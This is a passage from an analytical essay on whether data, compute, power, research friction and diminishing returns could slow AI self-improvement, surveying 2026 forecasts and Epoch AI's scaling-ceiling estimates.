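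Reed imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera, narrating their work and advising the AI when it gets stuck. He expects the recording to take months and the first attempt at training to fail, after which researchers would need more time to learn how to use the new kind of data. Such delays could lengthen an AI takeoff by several years.

Peter McIntyre's company, Trajectory Labs, builds environments that train models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. Designing these tasks takes expert attackers, who McIntyre says are already scarce. He says that trying to go too fast just produces "slop".

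Davidson replies in *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (Forethought, 2026) that data bottlenecks will slow an intelligence explosion but not prevent it. He expects automated researchers to find learning algorithms that need much less data. Human learning shows this is possible, since a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. If such an algorithm worked across many digital fields, a small amount of human data might be enough to check that it also worked elsewhere.

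Reed's argument is stronger for chipmaking than for the software loop, because an AI company already employs the experts its models need to learn from, and its own experiments keep producing new examples. Better learning algorithms would help the models use them. But Reed is right that efficient learning cannot replace the results of experiments nobody has run, and an automated researcher would need those results to learn which large projects succeed.

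Transformer quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as a sceptic who expected AI to need "mind-stretching amounts" of expert examples in every field. But by November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He had seen AI improve quickly in fields where results are easy to check, and he thinks AI research is one of them.

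*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) cites a study that Patel commissioned with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton. The study compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better model designs did. The main data improvements were better filtering and better synthetic data, which machine-learning researchers can produce without experts in other fields. On this evidence, a data shortage in pretraining is partly a labour shortage that AI could relieve. The finding is less relevant to McIntyre's problem, which arises later in training and requires outside experts.

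### The friction argument

Nathan Lambert predicted in March 2026 that self-improvement would be real but "lossy". He argues in Interconnects that the more agents and compute a company uses, the more it loses to repetition and other friction.

The first is that AI is good at improving a single score, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. Lambert says over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training is in the last 1–3% of performance, which researchers must gain without making the model worse at other things. He remembers similar excitement about AutoML, software that searched automatically for good model designs, when he was a doctoral student between 2017 and 2022, but it never changed his job.

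The second is that copies of a model tend to propose the same solutions, so each extra agent adds less. The intuition of a few top researchers and the time needed to run experiments then become the final limits. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, is similarly sceptical about large numbers of agents working in parallel. The third source is internal politics. Lambert thinks people will keep deciding who gets billions of dollars' worth of compute, though he considers this a minor friction.

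Patel answers the first point by arguing that AI research has general measures of success, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. A reader objected that defining a measure that AI can't game is most of the work. Patel replied that real breakthroughs tend to improve results on many measures at once. For example, the Transformer came out of work on translation and also turned out to be good at generating images.

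Patel is right that a laboratory can recognise a major breakthrough this way. Lambert's last 1–3% is a different problem, because small improvements on one measure often come with small losses on another. AI could therefore be very useful for finding new methods while people still have to combine them into a finished model.

Lambert expected 2026 to feel like a huge step, but predicted that progress would look more linear than exponential in hindsight. METR's later finding that progress had roughly doubled in speed does not refute him, since the pace could still level off after one jump. Another doubling in 2027 would be hard to reconcile with his prediction.

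### The diminishing-returns argument

Futurist and novelist Ramez Naam estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In his view, impressive AI scores bring much smaller gains in real research, ideas keep getting harder to find, and maintaining the pace takes exponentially more resources. Companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down.

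Naam refers to a model by Cunningham and colleagues, whose own rough calculation puts the loop much closer to the threshold. In their model, acceleration sustains itself if each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They estimate from engineers' reported speed-ups that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents arrived. It would have to be 1.7 times as large to reach the threshold.

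Both estimates could be far off. The 9% relies on engineers' reports of their own productivity, which tend to be too high, and engineering is only part of research. Correcting for this would move the figure towards Naam's. But Cunningham and colleagues see ample evidence that the gain per point has been rising, so an average over the whole period understates the current gain.

Naam also argued that there were no signs of acceleration, but METR's assessment contradicted this six weeks later. A doubled pace still doesn't prove the loop has passed the threshold, because coding agents could have given research a single large boost, and research compute was probably growing too.

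Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, two of the model's creators, explain in a July 2026 note for METR that acceleration could fade for lack of data, compute or experiments, or because AI gets better only at certain kinds of research. They do not think the evidence for any of these is overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their summary is fair, but the lack of overwhelming evidence is weak reassurance that no bottleneck lies ahead, because a constraint that does not yet bind would not yet have produced much evidence.

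### Estimating each ceiling separately

Another method is to estimate each limit directly and take the lowest. Epoch AI did this in 2024 when it studied whether training runs could keep growing until 2030. It estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow.

| Constraint | Largest feasible training run by 2030, in operations |
|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10^29 |
| Chip production | 9 × 10^29 |
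| Training data | 2 × 10^30 |
| Minimum time per training step | 3 × 10^31 |

Power gave the lowest ceiling, at about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4.

Taking the lowest central estimate as the overall limit is slightly too optimistic, because any of the four limits could turn out lower than expected. If the estimates are independent and each has a standard deviation of a factor of five, the median for whichever limit is lowest is about 1.4 × 10^29, roughly a third below the figure for power alone. Under the same assumptions, the chance that a limit other than power is lowest is about one in three.

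Two years later, neither power nor chips had stopped growth. Epoch AI had thought a single site with 1 to 5 gigawatts was plausible by 2030. In September 2026, it estimated that the largest operating AI data centre, Colossus 2, had 946 megawatts of IT power. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year.

The study's trend of fourfold annual growth in the size of training runs implied a run of about 10^27 operations three years after GPT-4. In Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt speculated that Anthropic's Mythos model had used about that much. But Anthropic has since disclosed that most of its 2026 models used less than a tenth of that amount. Epoch AI's ceilings may all be correct, but they describe how far companies could scale up training, and Anthropic made much of its progress in other ways.

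The method is harder to apply to the pace of research. If experiments and checking each take 10% of a project and nobody can shorten them, each on its own limits research to 10 times today's pace. Together they limit it to 5 times, so the lowest separate ceiling is twice as high as the real one. Workarounds have the opposite effect, making the estimated ceiling too low. The chip industry's roadmaps, for example, often correctly identified where existing methods would fail but not what engineers would do instead.

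Estimating a separate ceiling for each constraint is most useful for physical inputs over a few years, because analysts can count power stations and chip factories. It is least useful for research taste, which has no agreed unit of measurement.

### Forecasters' records

Forecasts of AI's effect on research suggest how well people can judge constraints in advance. In April 2026, Greenblatt estimated that AI tools had sped up engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic 1.6-fold, but overall AI progress only 1.15- to 1.2-fold. He thought overall progress had sped up less because engineering is only part of the work, research also needs compute for experiments, and better algorithms account for perhaps 60–80% of progress. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected a 1.15- to 1.3-fold speed-up for the year.

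Based on METR's findings, Greenblatt's forecast was probably too low, but METR's estimate is too uncertain to show by how much. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. At 1.3, the bottom of METR's plausible range, the same calculation gives 1.24, which is within Greenblatt's forecast.

The AI Futures Project's forecasters were more surprised. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), even their most aggressive forecast in August gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November. They calculate that AI research is now five months ahead of their old *AI 2027* scenario. Yet the more detailed model in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* had forecast that coding would be automated years later than in that scenario, largely because it predicted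 smaller early speed-ups. On this point at least, the added detail seems to have made the forecast worse.

Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason but reached no strong conclusion. A surprise like this shows that research was less constrained than they assumed, but not which assumption was wrong. Compute may be easier to replace than they thought, AI's research taste may have improved faster, or Anthropic may have had more research compute.

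They also reran the model, keeping only the simulations that matched METR's estimate. In these, the median date for an AI that could replace a company's human researchers was February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May made the date later. Updating on new evidence is sensible, but these simulations come from the tail of a model that had just failed, and they are the wrong ones to keep if METR's estimate is too high.

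Other forecasters have underestimated progress too. On 14 January, Ajeya Cotra predicted AI's software engineering abilities for 2026, and by February she had written in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that her predictions already felt "much too conservative". According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt raised his probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%.

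Forecasters sometimes expect too much progress as well as too little. Epoch AI reviewed forecasts for 2025 and found a benchmark on which scores fell short of predictions, although it thought chance might explain the miss. Forecasters should therefore widen their ranges as well as move their dates earlier.

Forecasters still disagree despite seeing the same public evidence. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at around 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, and Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. The next year or two should therefore be a fairly clear test of their forecasts.

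### Early signs and false alarms

An input's price may rise before it becomes the main constraint. If laboratories start paying much more for rented chips or expert-written training tasks, they probably expect to gain more from them. But chip prices also rise when more customers use finished models, which is unrelated to research. Experts' fees may rise because companies want harder tasks, even if plenty of people can write easy ones. A higher price is better evidence of an approaching constraint when a company pays it specifically for research and cuts other research spending to do so.

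Growing queues of experiments are another possible sign, especially if they keep growing after a company adds capacity. But AI agents can easily generate ideas that make a queue longer without making it more useful, so before buying chips, a company could run a random sample of the waiting experiments and see how many produce something useful. Queues also grow before a major release and shrink afterwards, so a company should compare queue lengths at the same point in successive release cycles.

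The third sign is that each addition of the same input yields a smaller gain. In the three-input example with σ = 0.5, labour's marginal effect falls from 0.65 to 0.48 when labour doubles, and to 0.32 when it doubles again. An analyst who saw this would know that something else was becoming scarce, but not whether it was compute or data. Gains can also fall because the easy ideas have run out or a benchmark is close to its maximum score. To tell these causes apart, a laboratory could give some teams more compute and others more data, then add the same amount of labour to all teams. If labour becomes productive again only in the teams with more compute, compute is the constraint. If it stays unproductive everywhere, the laboratory should check whether its benchmark can still measure improvements before concluding that ideas have become harder to find.
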